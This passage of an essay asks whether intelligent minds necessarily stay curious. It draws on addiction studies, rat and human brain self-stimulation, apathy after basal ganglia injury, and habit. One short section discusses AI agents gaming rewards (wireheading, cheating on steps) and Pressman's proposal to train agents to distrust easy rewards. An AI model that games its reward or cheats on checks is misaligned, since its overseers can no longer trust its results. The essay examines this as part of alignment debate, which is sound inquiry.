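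When people who are dependent on a drug explore less, the drug may be the cause, or they may have explored less before they started taking it. *Chronic nicotine increases midbrain dopamine neuron activity* found that long exposure to nicotine reduced exploration in mice, so the drug can be the cause in mice. The evidence in people is weaker. If drinking reduced exploration, people with more severe drinking problems might be expected to explore less, but Morris and colleagues found no relationship between the two. With a group of only 32, they could easily have missed one.

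Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Slower Learning Rates from Negative Outcomes in Substance Use Disorder*, retested 83 of the 147 patients after a year. Their average score on a ten-point questionnaire about drug problems had fallen from 7.6 to 2.7, but they still learned more slowly from losses than healthy people did. Smith and colleagues suggest that this slow learning may be a lasting trait that makes people vulnerable to drugs. However, nobody had tested these patients before they took drugs, and lasting damage from the drugs would produce the same result.

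### Novelty-seeking and the first dose

Studies that follow people from before they first take drugs suggest that many future users are unusually keen on new experiences. Cloninger, Sigvardsson and Bohman (1988), in *Childhood Personality Predicts Alcohol Abuse in Young Adults*, rated the temperaments of 431 Swedish eleven-year-olds and followed them to age 27. Those who were high in novelty-seeking and did little to avoid harm were the most likely to abuse alcohol early.

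Experiments with rats can separate starting a drug from becoming unable to stop. In *High Impulsivity Predicts the Switch to Compulsive Cocaine-Taking*, Belin, Mar and colleagues (2008) found that rats which ran about most in an unfamiliar place were quick to start giving themselves cocaine, but impulsive rats were the ones that later kept taking it even when it came with electric shocks. Running about may be a poor measure of interest in novelty, though. In *High-Novelty-Preference Rats Are Predisposed to Compulsive Cocaine Self-Administration*, Belin, Berson and colleagues (2011) found that rats which preferred a new compartment to a familiar one were more prone to compulsive use. A taste for novelty therefore seems to have made the rats more likely to fix on a single reward.

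More intelligent people are more likely to use some drugs. *Intelligence across Childhood in Relation to Illegal Drug Use in Adulthood* (White and Batty, 2012) used records of nearly 8,000 people born in Britain in 1970. At age 30, women who had scored high on intelligence tests at five were more than twice as likely as low-scoring women to have used cannabis or cocaine in the past year. High-scoring men were about 50% more likely than low-scoring men to have used amphetamines. This may be because intelligent people are more open to new experience. Stanek and Ones reported a modest correlation between intelligence and openness.

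A defender of convergence can claim some support from this. If able people try drugs partly out of curiosity about their effects, dependence may also start with curiosity. But White and Batty counted any use in the past year, and most people who use a drug never become dependent on it. Smith and colleagues' patients had scored well below the healthy group on a reading test used to estimate earlier intelligence. More able people may be more likely to try drugs but less likely to develop problems with them. If so, people who are both highly intelligent and severely dependent would be fairly rare.

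### Halsted and other dependent doctors

Even if such cases are rare, a single person could refute the universal claim, and the American surgeon William Halsted (1852–1922) is probably the best-known candidate. In 1884, soon after news that cocaine could numb the eye, Halsted and several colleagues in New York began injecting themselves with it. They found that an injection beside a nerve numbed the whole area the nerve served, an important advance in anaesthesia. Several of them also became addicted. The following year Halsted published an article on cocaine that opened with a long, almost unreadable sentence, and he then spent months in a psychiatric hospital. He came out dependent on morphine, which his doctors had probably given him in place of cocaine.

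Halsted later became the first chief of surgery at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. He developed new operations for hernia and breast cancer, introduced rubber gloves to the operating room, and set up a training system that American surgery largely adopted. His colleague William Osler wrote in a private history of the hospital, sealed until 1969, that for years Halsted could not get below three grains of morphine a day, or about 200 milligrams, and that he worked comfortably on this dose. By 1898 he had reduced it by half.

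Halsted therefore satisfies the condition that the mind stays capable about as well as anyone could. He remained dependent for decades but kept exploring. He continued to experiment on animals, studied the glands of the neck, and revised his own operations. He had been outgoing as a young man in New York but became withdrawn and took long holidays away from the hospital, so dependence may well have narrowed his social life. His morphine was also pure, legal at first, and easy for a surgeon to obtain. Someone who must find a street dealer every day has less time for anything else, so some of the narrowing in other users may come from the search for the drug rather than its effect on the brain.

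Larger studies of doctors show that ability often survives dependence, although they do not measure curiosity. *Five Year Outcomes in a Cohort Study of Physicians Treated for Substance Use Disorders in the United States* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008) followed 802 doctors in state monitoring programmes. Five years later, 631 of them (79%) had a licence and were working, 87 had lost their licences and 30 had died. Of the 647 who completed the programme and returned to supervised practice, only 19% ever failed a drug or alcohol test. Because the doctors had to stop taking drugs to keep working, these results reveal little about how well they thought while dependent. They also had unusually strong reasons to stop, since failing a random test could end their careers.

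### Soldiers who stopped

During the Vietnam War, American soldiers could buy cheap and very pure heroin. The sociologist Lee Robins interviewed about 900 men who had returned to the United States in September 1971, and reviewed the results in *Vietnam Veterans' Rapid Recovery from Heroin Addiction* (1993). Almost half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about one in five had become addicted. Only 5% of the addicted men were addicted again within about ten months of coming home, and only 12% within three years. Many used heroin again after their return without becoming dependent.

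These men had left behind the war, the cheap supply and the places where they took the drug. Heyman's theory fits the result because heroin had become expensive while jobs, families and girlfriends had become available. Incentive sensitisation can also fit it, since the men were now far from the old cues. On either explanation, how much heroin narrowed their lives depended heavily on where they were.

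For other people, dependence lasts much longer. In *A 33-Year Follow-up of Narcotics Addicts*, Hser, Hoffman and colleagues (2001) traced 581 men who had entered a compulsory treatment programme in California in the early 1960s. By 1997, 284 of them had died. Of the 242 they could interview, about a fifth tested positive for opiates. Men sent to treatment by a court were probably more severely affected than the average soldier in Vietnam, and they went home to the same neighbourhoods. Dependence can last a lifetime, but whether it does is influenced a good deal by a person's surroundings.

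Rats often choose another reward over a drug when experimenters offer one. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) found that 94% of rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to cocaine. In *Volitional Social Interaction Prevents Drug Addiction in Rat Models*, Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that rats, including those that met the researchers' criteria for addiction, would give up heroin or methamphetamine for time with another rat. Older experiments may have made drugs look more irresistible than they are, because laboratory rats usually have little else to do.

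Higgins, Budney and colleagues (1994), in *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, gave all 40 of their patients counselling, and gave half of them vouchers for goods each time they passed a drug test. The patients with vouchers stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 consecutive weeks, compared with 6 for the others. This suggests that their cocaine use was not a fixed compulsion, since it responded to incentives.

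These experiments show that a dependent animal or person can still respond to other rewards, but not that dependence had been suppressing curiosity. Sweet water, company and shopping vouchers all competed with drugs, and none offers much to discover. Whether discovery is also rewarding depends on the individual.

### Willing and unwilling addicts

Persistent drug use matters less as a counterexample if the person regrets it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used addiction to analyse this kind of conflict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He distinguished first-order desires to do something, such as take heroin, from second-order desires about one's own desires, such as wishing not to want heroin. He was most interested in second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves a person to act.

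Harry Frankfurt imagined three addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain. He sides with the wish to abstain but takes the drug anyway. The "wanton" has the same conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is glad to be addicted and would do what he could to restore the craving if it began to fade.

An unwilling addict may still value discovery, like the depressed scientist who has stopped inquiring, and if so he does not count against the universal claim. Wantons are harder to classify because they may have no considered view about inquiry, and a defender could say that they have not used their intelligence to examine their lives. Only the willing addict could give the kind of approval that a good counterexample needs, and even his approval might not be enough, because he may love the drug but regret losing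 his interest in physics. To refute the claim, he would have to reflect on that loss, understand it clearly, and still be content without the interest.

Research on dependence will tend to miss willing addicts. All the patients in *Imprecise action selection in substance use disorder* were seeking treatment, and someone who is happy to be addicted has little reason to seek it. So the fact that most people in clinics want to stop does not show that willing addicts are rare. Robinson and Berridge's theory suggests that the most severely addicted will often be unwilling. Sensitisation increases the urge to take the drug without adding to the pleasure, so the person has less and less reason to endorse taking it.

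In *Drug Use for Grown-Ups* (2021), the neuroscientist Carl Hart defends his own drug use. He describes taking heroin regularly and argues that responsible adults should be free to do so. Hart says he is not addicted, and he has continued to research, teach and write, so the life he defends includes both heroin and inquiry.

A willing addict may sincerely approve of his addiction only because he is addicted, as with the pill for titanium cubes. A choice made while free of the drug would be stronger evidence. Some people do return to heroin after years without it, but they usually describe this as a relapse rather than a considered decision. Hardly anyone takes a first dose to lose interest in other things.

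### Why most people leave heroin alone

Pressman uses heroin to argue that capable minds can avoid wireheading. Taking heroin is about as close as a person can come to wireheading without an electrode in the brain. An ordinary adult could work out how to get some, but most never do. Pressman thinks they have learned to fear it. When heroin was new, he writes, many people hoped it would bring an age of pleasure. (Bayer, which put it on sale in 1898, marketed it mainly as a cough medicine.) In his account, people then saw that users became dependent and worked less, and they responded with laws and social norms. Later generations have grown up afraid of the drug before they encounter it.

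Pressman wants developers to give AI agents a similar aversion. An agent would start on tasks whose results are easy to check, where cheating on a small step ruins the larger plan. It would learn to distrust easy rewards before it became clever enough to find the most tempting ones. Pressman admits that blocking crude early forms of cheating is not enough by itself and only delays the problem, and he compares it to a baby gate.

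People who avoid heroin are more likely to mention death, prison, withdrawal, or the loss of a job or a family than an end to their exploring. Avoiding it in order to keep exploring would support convergence, but the other reasons apply to nearly anyone, including someone who wants only to run the same small shop for forty years and never learn anything new. The AI that wants only titanium cubes would have similar reasons. Avoiding a drug protects whatever a mind already cares about, so the heroin example supports Pressman's estimate about wireheading much more than it does his estimates about boredom and active learning.

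Individual psychology may also account for only part of the protection. American soldiers in Vietnam had grown up in a country that feared heroin, yet almost half of them tried heroin or opium when the drugs were cheap and their friends were taking them. Most of those who became addicted stopped after they went home. War is an unusual strain, and the soldiers were young, but learned fear seems to work much better when combined with high prices, the law and disapproving relatives.

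Intelligence still matters, because people need it to learn from what drugs do to others, but somebody has to be harmed first. In 1884 there was little reason to fear cocaine, and Halsted and his colleagues, who were able, well trained and very interested in what it could do, injected themselves with it.

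## Electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system

Someone dependent on heroin still has to raise money and find a dealer. A person with an electrode in the right part of the brain needs even less contact with the world, because pressing a button delivers the reward. The word for such a person, "wirehead", comes from science fiction. According to WordDisk's *Wirehead (science fiction)*, wireheads in Larry Niven's stories usually die because the pleasure makes them neglect their basic needs. Surgeons have implanted similar electrodes in a small number of real patients, with less dramatic results.

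### Rats that pressed for current

The psychologist James Olds and the graduate student Peter Milner discovered by accident in Montreal that rats will seek out electrical stimulation of some parts of the brain. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), they meant to put an electrode in a rat's midbrain, but Olds was new to the surgery and placed it much further forward. They put the rat on a table top and switched on the current whenever it was in a particular spot, such as a corner. The rat kept going back there, and when Olds chose a different spot, it came to prefer that one instead. Milner then built a box in which rats could turn on the current themselves by pressing a bar. Olds and Milner (1954) reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*.

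*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) described how strong the effect could be. Each press of a pedal gave the rat at most half a second of current, and the rat had to release it and press again for more. When the pedal delivered no current, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour after that. With an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, a region near the base of the brain, they often pressed about 5,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain to reach the current than hungry rats did to reach food.

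These rats explored only briefly. After the first jolt, a rat sniffed in every corner of the box and handled whatever was in its way until it stepped on the pedal again. After two or three presses, it stopped wandering. This roughly matches the best strategy in the lever calculation, which is to search until an excellent option turns up and then stick to it.

The position of the electrode made a large difference. A rat with an electrode in the forebrain pressed the lever 1,000 times a day, whether it had access for one hour or all day. Rats also did not always choose the strongest current. *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows that two rats, each with one lever for raising the current and another for lowering it, switched between the levers often enough to keep the current within narrow limits.

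The best-known result is that rats will starve themselves for stimulation. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested this with 16 rats that had learned to press levers for stimulation. The rats could get food only during one half-hour session a day, and for four days a second lever in the same box offered stimulation. Eight almost completely neglected the food. The same eight neglected water in a separate test, while the other eight kept working for both.

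Rossi and Stutz tested whether the current made the rats feel full. They recorded when each rat had stimulated itself and later replayed the same pattern of current while only the food or water lever worked. This did not reduce the rats' eating or drinking, so the earlier neglect seems to have been a real preference. All eight had electrodes in or near the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres central to reward. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle itself.

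The rats showed this preference at certain electrode sites and under a schedule that made them choose between food and stimulation. A rat that spent its half-hour on stimulation could not eat later, so the experiment doesn't show that a rat with food always in reach would starve. The urge to press could also fade quickly. In Olds's account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, a rat whose current had been switched off pressed about seven more times and then went to sleep. Drug cravings, by contrast, can return months after the last dose.

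### Heath's patient B-19

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into the brains of psychiatric patients in 1950. His most notorious subject was a 24-year-old gay man he called B-19, who had epilepsy, used many drugs and thought about suicide daily. Heath wanted to find out whether pleasurable stimulation could make him heterosexual.

Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's 1972 report on patient B-19. For limited periods, B-19 had a device with buttons that stimulated different parts of his brain. In one three-hour period, he pressed the button for the septal region, in the forebrain, 1,200 times. On two other occasions he pressed it 1,500 and 900 times. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested whenever someone took the device away. Heath later hired a prostitute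 to have sex with B-19 in the laboratory while he was wired up.

Critics condemn this work for trying to treat homosexuality, which is not an illness. A review of a book about Heath in The New York Review of Books argues that much of B-19's distress may have come from a society that shamed gay people. B-19 was in police custody when he agreed to take part, so it is doubtful that he could freely refuse, although a former colleague of Heath's said that B-19 had asked for help with his sexuality. The surgery was also dangerous. Two early patients died from brain abscesses, according to Baumeister's *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (2000), which the review cites. Heath continued to implant electrodes after these deaths, and gave some patients LSD and mescaline to provoke psychosis so that he could study it. Baumeister considers the programme "dubious and precarious" even by the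 standards of its time.

The evidence is also poor. The study had one subject and no control condition, and Heath badly wanted a particular result. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused him of reading what he wanted into his data. Valenstein also told Colvile (2016), in *The man who fried gay people's brains*, that people he had spoken to said many of Heath's patients pressed the button because they thought Heath wanted them to. B-19 depended on Heath for his treatment, so he had an obvious reason to please him.

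Even if Heath's numbers are right, they are weak evidence about curiosity, because many people would press a pleasant button if they were bored in a psychiatric ward. The sessions lasted hours, and nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone offered B-19 something interesting to do instead.

### A compulsion that lasted two years

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a better-documented case. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She soon noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations.

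Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length. She ran the stimulator continuously at 75% of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength. At her worst she did this all day, neglecting her family and personal hygiene. She tampered with the device to get more current and developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Over two years she had frequent anxiety attacks, periods of drinking too much water, and long stretches when she did almost nothing.

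This woman came about as close to Niven's wireheads as any known patient. The stimulation displaced washing and family life for much longer than a laboratory session, and it presumably displaced curiosity too. But like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, she did not approve of it. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, and each time she soon demanded it back.

Portenoy and colleagues found that her verbal abilities also deteriorated during stimulation, although she got better at visual and spatial problems. *The Erotic Button*, a blog post based on the full report, gives her IQ as 99 around the time of the implant and 88 three years later, and says her memory score fell from about 96 to 64. The electrode may not have caused all of this, because she also had severe pain, a history of alcohol abuse and a methadone prescription. Whatever the cause, her intellect and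 her activity declined together, so she is a weak counterexample to convergent curiosity.

### Why people press

Pressing a button 5,000 times an hour does not necessarily mean that the stimulation is very pleasant, because a current that triggered wanting without much liking would also cause repeated pressing. Olds and Milner's contemporaries assumed that an animal worked for a reward because the reward was pleasant, and on that assumption such a high rate must mean enormous pleasure.

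That interpretation fits the woman with the thalamic electrode. According to *The Erotic Button*, she called the sensation "pleasant discomfort", and it kept her near orgasm without letting her reach it. Berridge told the blogger that nobody would sign up for such an electrode based on her description. He sees a large gap between how little she seems to have enjoyed the stimulation and how badly she wanted to repeat it.

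A related effect in rats could help explain very high press counts. *Dopamine and Beyond* describes "priming", in which a recent burst of stimulation makes a rat work harder for the next one. If this happens in people, each press could help create the urge for another, and a total of 1,500 presses would be weak evidence of how good any single press felt. It is impossible to tell how much of B-19's pressing came from urge and how much from pleasure, because he reported pleasure but may have said what Heath hoped to hear.

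Some patients had more practical reasons for stimulating themselves. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, an extract from a book by the brain researcher José Delgado, describes a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. For 17 weeks he had a set of buttons that stimulated his brain. The one he pressed most made him feel "good", as though he were approaching an orgasm, but he never reached one and often became impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he may have pressed it partly to stay awake.

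Heath concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients would stimulate themselves at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. One of the two men in the study most often chose a site in the thalamus that made him irritable. Stimulation there gave him the feeling that he could almost recall a memory, and he kept pressing the button to bring it into focus. He seems to have been trying to find something out, though his press count alone would have suggested that he was seeking pleasure.

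### Patients who could ask for more

Deep brain stimulation is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, and doctors also use it experimentally for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Certain settings cause euphoria in some patients, who, unlike rats, can say which setting they would choose.

The New York Review of Books describes a German case from 2012, in which doctors adjusted an implant in a young man with OCD and anxiety while he rated his mood. At one volt he was still sad and anxious. At four volts he rated his happiness at ten out of ten and his anxiety at zero. At five he was so euphoric that he felt he was losing control. He asked for four volts rather than the more euphoric five, but his doctors refused and set the implant at three, which left him "relatively happy". Because they refused, nobody found out how months at four volts would have affected his other interests.

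Other patients have experienced the same thing briefly. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 people, seven of whom became unusually elated for about two days after a change in stimulation settings. Most enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, but two found it a bit too much. Two days of elation is too short to count as turning away from exploration, and elated people may explore more. In interviews reported in *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD*, one patient said that colours looked brighter once the current was on, while another felt happier but also more indifferent.

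A Dutch patient, "Mr. B", is a more interesting case because he never tired of the same songs while his stimulator was working. He had lived with severe OCD for forty years and had never cared much about music. About six months after his stimulation began, he heard Johnny Cash on the radio, and from then on he listened to nothing else. He lost interest when the battery ran down and regained it when the power returned.

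Mr. B was content with this and did not feel compelled to listen, so he meets the test of endorsement better than the woman with the thalamic electrode. (His wife, who thought he had also become socially inappropriate, said, "This is not the man I married.") But the change concerned only music, which he had paid little attention to before. Relief from OCD may have left him freer to explore everything else.

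### Sick patients and free choices

A defender of the convergence claim can fairly object that these cases involve a handful of ill people under medical supervision. B-19 was suicidal, the woman with the thalamic electrode was in constant pain, and the OCD patients had disorders severe enough to justify brain surgery. Heath reported that septal stimulation had much less effect on people who were already happy. His claims need caution, but if this one is right, compulsive pressing may depend on misery, and a contented person might press the button a few times and then return to other activities.

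These patients wanted implants to relieve pain or compulsions, not to stop exploring. The euphoria was a side effect, so none of them endorsed the change beforehand, either. The woman's case suggests that an artificial signal can overpower a person's other motives, but she may still have valued them, as drug users may.

The lack of healthy subjects also weakens the opposite argument, that capable people would leave such a button alone. Hardly anyone has had the chance to decide. Heath controlled when B-19 had his device, and the German patient's doctors set his voltage. A healthy person who wanted an electrode for pleasure would struggle to find a surgeon, risk bleeding or infection in the brain, and might feel nothing. According to *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*, about two-thirds of electrode contacts have no noticeable effect on mood.

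## Loss of drive after brain injury with intellect intact

Drugs and electrodes supply something that a person may want more than exploring, while a few kinds of brain injury leave people wanting hardly anything. These patients can still walk, talk and reason, but they may sit in the same chair all day unless somebody prompts them, and they report that their minds are empty.

Neurologists' names for the condition include auto-activation deficit, psychic akinesia and athymhormia. Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, describe it as a failure to activate thought, feeling and behaviour spontaneously, which external stimulation can completely reverse. Laplane's group had earlier called it psychic akinesia ("akinesia" means lack of movement). Two French psychiatrists coined "athymhormia", from Greek words for mood and impulse, in 1922 for a form of schizophrenia.

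The usual cause is damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain that help people select and start actions. They include the caudate nucleus and the globus pallidus. But such damage often has other effects instead. In *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, Bhatia and Marsden (1994) found a marked loss of initiative in 28% of patients with caudate damage and in 10% of those with damage to the lentiform nucleus, which contains the globus pallidus.

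### The patients

Dominique Laplane, a neurologist in Paris, described the first well-known case, a previously healthy young man whose reaction to a wasp sting in 1968 damaged his brain. *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981) reports that he had strong compulsions and a "mental vacuum", but no anxiety. According to a later account quoted in *Empty mind* (2002), a review by the psychologist Bernard Baars, he had been an active businessman but did almost nothing all day after the sting. In time he managed to buy a newspaper, read it quickly and watch television. When somebody prompted him, he could play high-level bridge, which takes memory, planning and inference about hidden cards. His condition surprised him but did not bore him.

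Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984) reported three more patients like this in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*. They had recovered from toxic brain damage with normal intellectual capacities and few or no problems with movement. All three became active when someone stimulated them.

Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes in more detail two men who had small strokes in both caudate nuclei. One, a 64-year-old retired police officer, made no plans and showed no concern for his family or himself. He never asked for food, even after more than a day without any, and ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites.

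The other man was a 60-year-old university professor, widely respected in his field. He used to start work as early as three in the morning, and he gardened, read and enjoyed fine cooking. Within a few weeks he lost interest in all of it. He still taught sometimes, but only as a routine, and he attended board meetings but never spoke first. "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm," he told Habib. He sat in silence until Habib asked his first question, then answered briefly and appropriately. When Habib asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always gave much the same answer: "No, I'm just thinking of nothing, no idea, no question, no thought at all." Habib followed him for more than seven years, and he did not change.

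Depression does not seem to explain the loss of drive, because depressed people usually feel sad and dwell on gloomy thoughts, and neither man did. Patients also notice what is happening to them. Habib describes a 19-year-old woman with carbon monoxide poisoning whose parents found her badly sunburnt on a beach, still lying where she had settled under an umbrella hours earlier. According to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, she had felt the heat as the shade moved off her but made no effort to follow it.

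### How intact the intellect is

The professor's general intellect was high and his memory was intact, and the police officer's results were normal on most tests. But both men did worse on tests of executive function, which covers planning, switching between tasks and suppressing automatic responses. The police officer was moderately impaired on two of these tests. The professor was markedly impaired on one, the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which a person has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number after being told only whether each choice is right. After 50 attempts, he still had not found the first rule.

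A defender of the convergence claim can fairly call the man's failure on the Wisconsin test a gap in his intelligence. But unlike most questions in an intelligence test, the Wisconsin test required him to think of possible rules and try them out, and he may have failed it for the same reason that he sat in silence. If so, intelligence is hard to separate completely from exploration, since some problems can't be solved without a little exploration.

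Ordinary intelligence tests can hide this difficulty because the examiner supplies the questions. According to Scientific American, patients pass as long as the examiner keeps urging them on. A normal score therefore shows that someone can solve problems when another person prompts them.

Other patients vary in whether they also have cognitive deficits. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who had executive deficits and produced false memories, and who is therefore a poor example of a capable mind without drive. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues (1989) reported eight patients who had kept their intellect but otherwise resembled people with frontal lobe damage. In the seven they scanned, the front of the frontal lobes was less active than other brain regions. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition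 and Motivation*, a later case report, notes that executive deficits often accompany the syndrome but that some patients have none.

Habib summarises the case of a travelling salesman of 58 who lost his initiative after two small strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals from the basal ganglia to the cortex. The strokes also impaired his memory and abstract reasoning. Over the next twelve months, his memory and reasoning recovered, but his inertia remained. If poor reasoning had caused his loss of drive, his drive should have returned as his reasoning improved.

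### Squeezing for money

Patients might do nothing because rewards no longer mean anything to them, or because rewards still register but no longer produce effort. Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, tried to distinguish these explanations by testing 13 patients with auto-activation deficit and 13 unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease. In one task, the researchers told participants how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, participants could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a rough sign of emotional arousal.

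The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the Parkinson's patients did, and their skin responded to the money in the same way. But only the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for larger sums. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage had disconnected action from the evaluation of rewards. Parkinson's disease often causes apathy, though, so a comparison with healthy people might have revealed a weakened emotional response as well.

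Nobody offered these patients an interesting answer instead of money, but if curiosity works in a similar way, a patient might still find a fact interesting on hearing it and never look for another. Defenders of convergence could then explain the patient the same way as the depressed scientist, who still values inquiry. The professor is harder for them to explain, because he said he felt no liking for what he did.

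### A drug that brought interest back

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a 41-year-old man, KD, who had strokes in both globi pallidi. He had been outgoing, but after the strokes he spent most of the day at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. Although he had been a music enthusiast, he never set up his music system after moving flat because he "couldn't be bothered". He asked no questions in conversation. His verbal and performance IQ were normal.

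KD played a game in which he watched a light turn from red to amber to green and then had to move his eyes to a target as fast as possible. The payment in pence, t milliseconds after green, was:

R = 150 × e^(−t/100)

An eye movement 63 milliseconds after green earned about 80 pence, and one after 280 milliseconds earned about 9. Moving before green cost 10 pence. People need about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, so they could earn a large sum only by guessing when green would come and beginning early. Healthy men of about KD's age made more early movements as they went on, from about 31% of the first hundred trials to 45% of the third hundred. KD stayed at about 8% and showed no sign of learning that early movements paid.

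An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, the share of KD's movements that were early rose from 14% to 43% over the session. The same dose had no significant effect on 12 healthy volunteers. KD took levodopa for months, and his apathy improved moderately. When he stopped for four weeks, he largely returned to waiting for green. He then took ropinirole, a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors, and earned 27 pence a trial, up from 14 before any treatment and level with the best of the healthy volunteers.

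KD might have waited for green out of caution rather than lack of motivation. Adam and colleagues therefore also used a task without penalties, in which quick eye movements to one side earned money but those to the other did not. Healthy people were 13 milliseconds faster towards the paying side. KD's difference was only 1 millisecond before treatment, but 27 milliseconds after his first dose of levodopa. The difference became insignificant when he stopped the drug, and returned when he took ropinirole.

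KD also talked more spontaneously on ropinirole, took more interest in events around him and found a job. He is only one patient, and he did not take a placebo for comparison, though some of the healthy volunteers did. Still, his case is probably the clearest evidence that a person's intellect and initiative can vary separately, because his IQ was normal even while he was apathetic.

### Dopamine drugs and novelty in Parkinson's disease

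People with Parkinson's disease gradually lose dopamine, a chemical that also contributes to craving in drug users, and many become apathetic. *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* notes that apathy is common in "off" periods, when the medication is not working well. Dopamine drugs help some apathetic patients but not others. According to *Apathy, Novelty Processing, and the P3 Potential in Parkinson's Disease*, those who do not respond have shrinkage in parts of the basal ganglia, which may leave too little healthy tissue for the drugs to act on.

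The drugs can also change how much patients like novelty. Bódi, Kéri and colleagues (2009), in *Reward-learning and the novelty-seeking personality*, tested young patients before they had taken any medication and again after 12 weeks on ropinirole or a similar drug. At first the patients scored below healthy people on a novelty-seeking questionnaire, and treatment corrected this. The treatment is unlikely to have made them much more intelligent, so the result, like KD's recovery, suggests that the strength of the drive to explore depends partly on brain chemistry that has little to do with reasoning ability.

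Dopamine appears to affect more than curiosity, however. The questionnaire also measures impulsiveness and extravagance. On dopamine drugs, some Parkinson's patients gamble or shop compulsively, and others spend hours sorting objects or taking household gadgets apart, a habit neurologists call punding. The drugs seem to make many activities more compelling, including very repetitive ones.

### Keeping an ability and acquiring it

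These patients meet two of the conditions for a counterexample better than drug users do. They explore less in almost every area instead of shifting their exploration to a new object, and the change can last for years. But they don't clearly approve of the change. The professor never complained, but that doesn't mean he judged his new life to be good. He resembles Frankfurt's wanton, who does not care which of his desires he acts on, except that the professor had hardly any desires.

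A bigger limitation is that patients with auto-activation deficit lose their drive in general. Their curiosity disappears along with their appetite, ambition and concern for their families. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind that pursues titanium cubes with great energy but has no love of discovery, and these cases do not show that a mind could lack curiosity while staying so strongly motivated.

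These cases even give some support to John David Pressman's view that boredom keeps a mind running. Patients who feel no boredom may lie still for hours, and some fall into loops. One of Laplane's patients had to count until he reached a multiple of nine, and Scientific American mentions another who could not stop counting ceiling tiles. Relatives have to prompt the patients to act, as boredom might otherwise do. The patients are still intelligent in that they can solve problems, but they can't look after themselves.

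The patients also acquired their abilities before they were injured. The professor built up his knowledge during decades of energetic work, and the businessman presumably learned bridge while he still enjoyed it. Their cases show that an adult can keep much of an ability after losing the drive to explore, at least for a time, though Habib does not say when in the seven years the professor took his tests. They don't show whether anyone could acquire the ability without that drive. KD's results in the game suggest that this might be difficult, because without dopamine treatment he did not learn from experience what healthy players learned within a few hundred trials. Testing the developmental argument would require someone who lost this drive in infancy and still became highly capable, and the youngest of these patients was 19.

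## Habit and ageing

Most people who explore less than they once did have no brain injury but have found a job, a partner and a brand of coffee that suit them, and see no reason to look further. Robin Hanson cited this kind of life in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2009 essay on boredom (also collected in *All of Robin_Hanson2's Comments + Replies*), objecting to its claim that people want a steady supply of novelty that teaches them something. He asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He wrote that quite a few people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years, as long as the pay, status and sex keep coming. If they want a new car every year or a promotion every two years, they want it as a sign of status, and neither expect nor want to learn anything from it.

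One reply asked whether these people ate the same food every day or watched the same film every time they went to the cinema, and suggested that their lives looked monotonous only from a distance. Another predicted that they would find a world nearly as static as a video game unbearable. Participants then disagreed about what counts as new. One pointed out that people happily play Mario Kart thousands of times. Another answered that a practised player may keep noticing small details, as the commenter did whenever they rewatched *King Kong*. A third objected that if watching the same film again counts as novelty, people need a different word.

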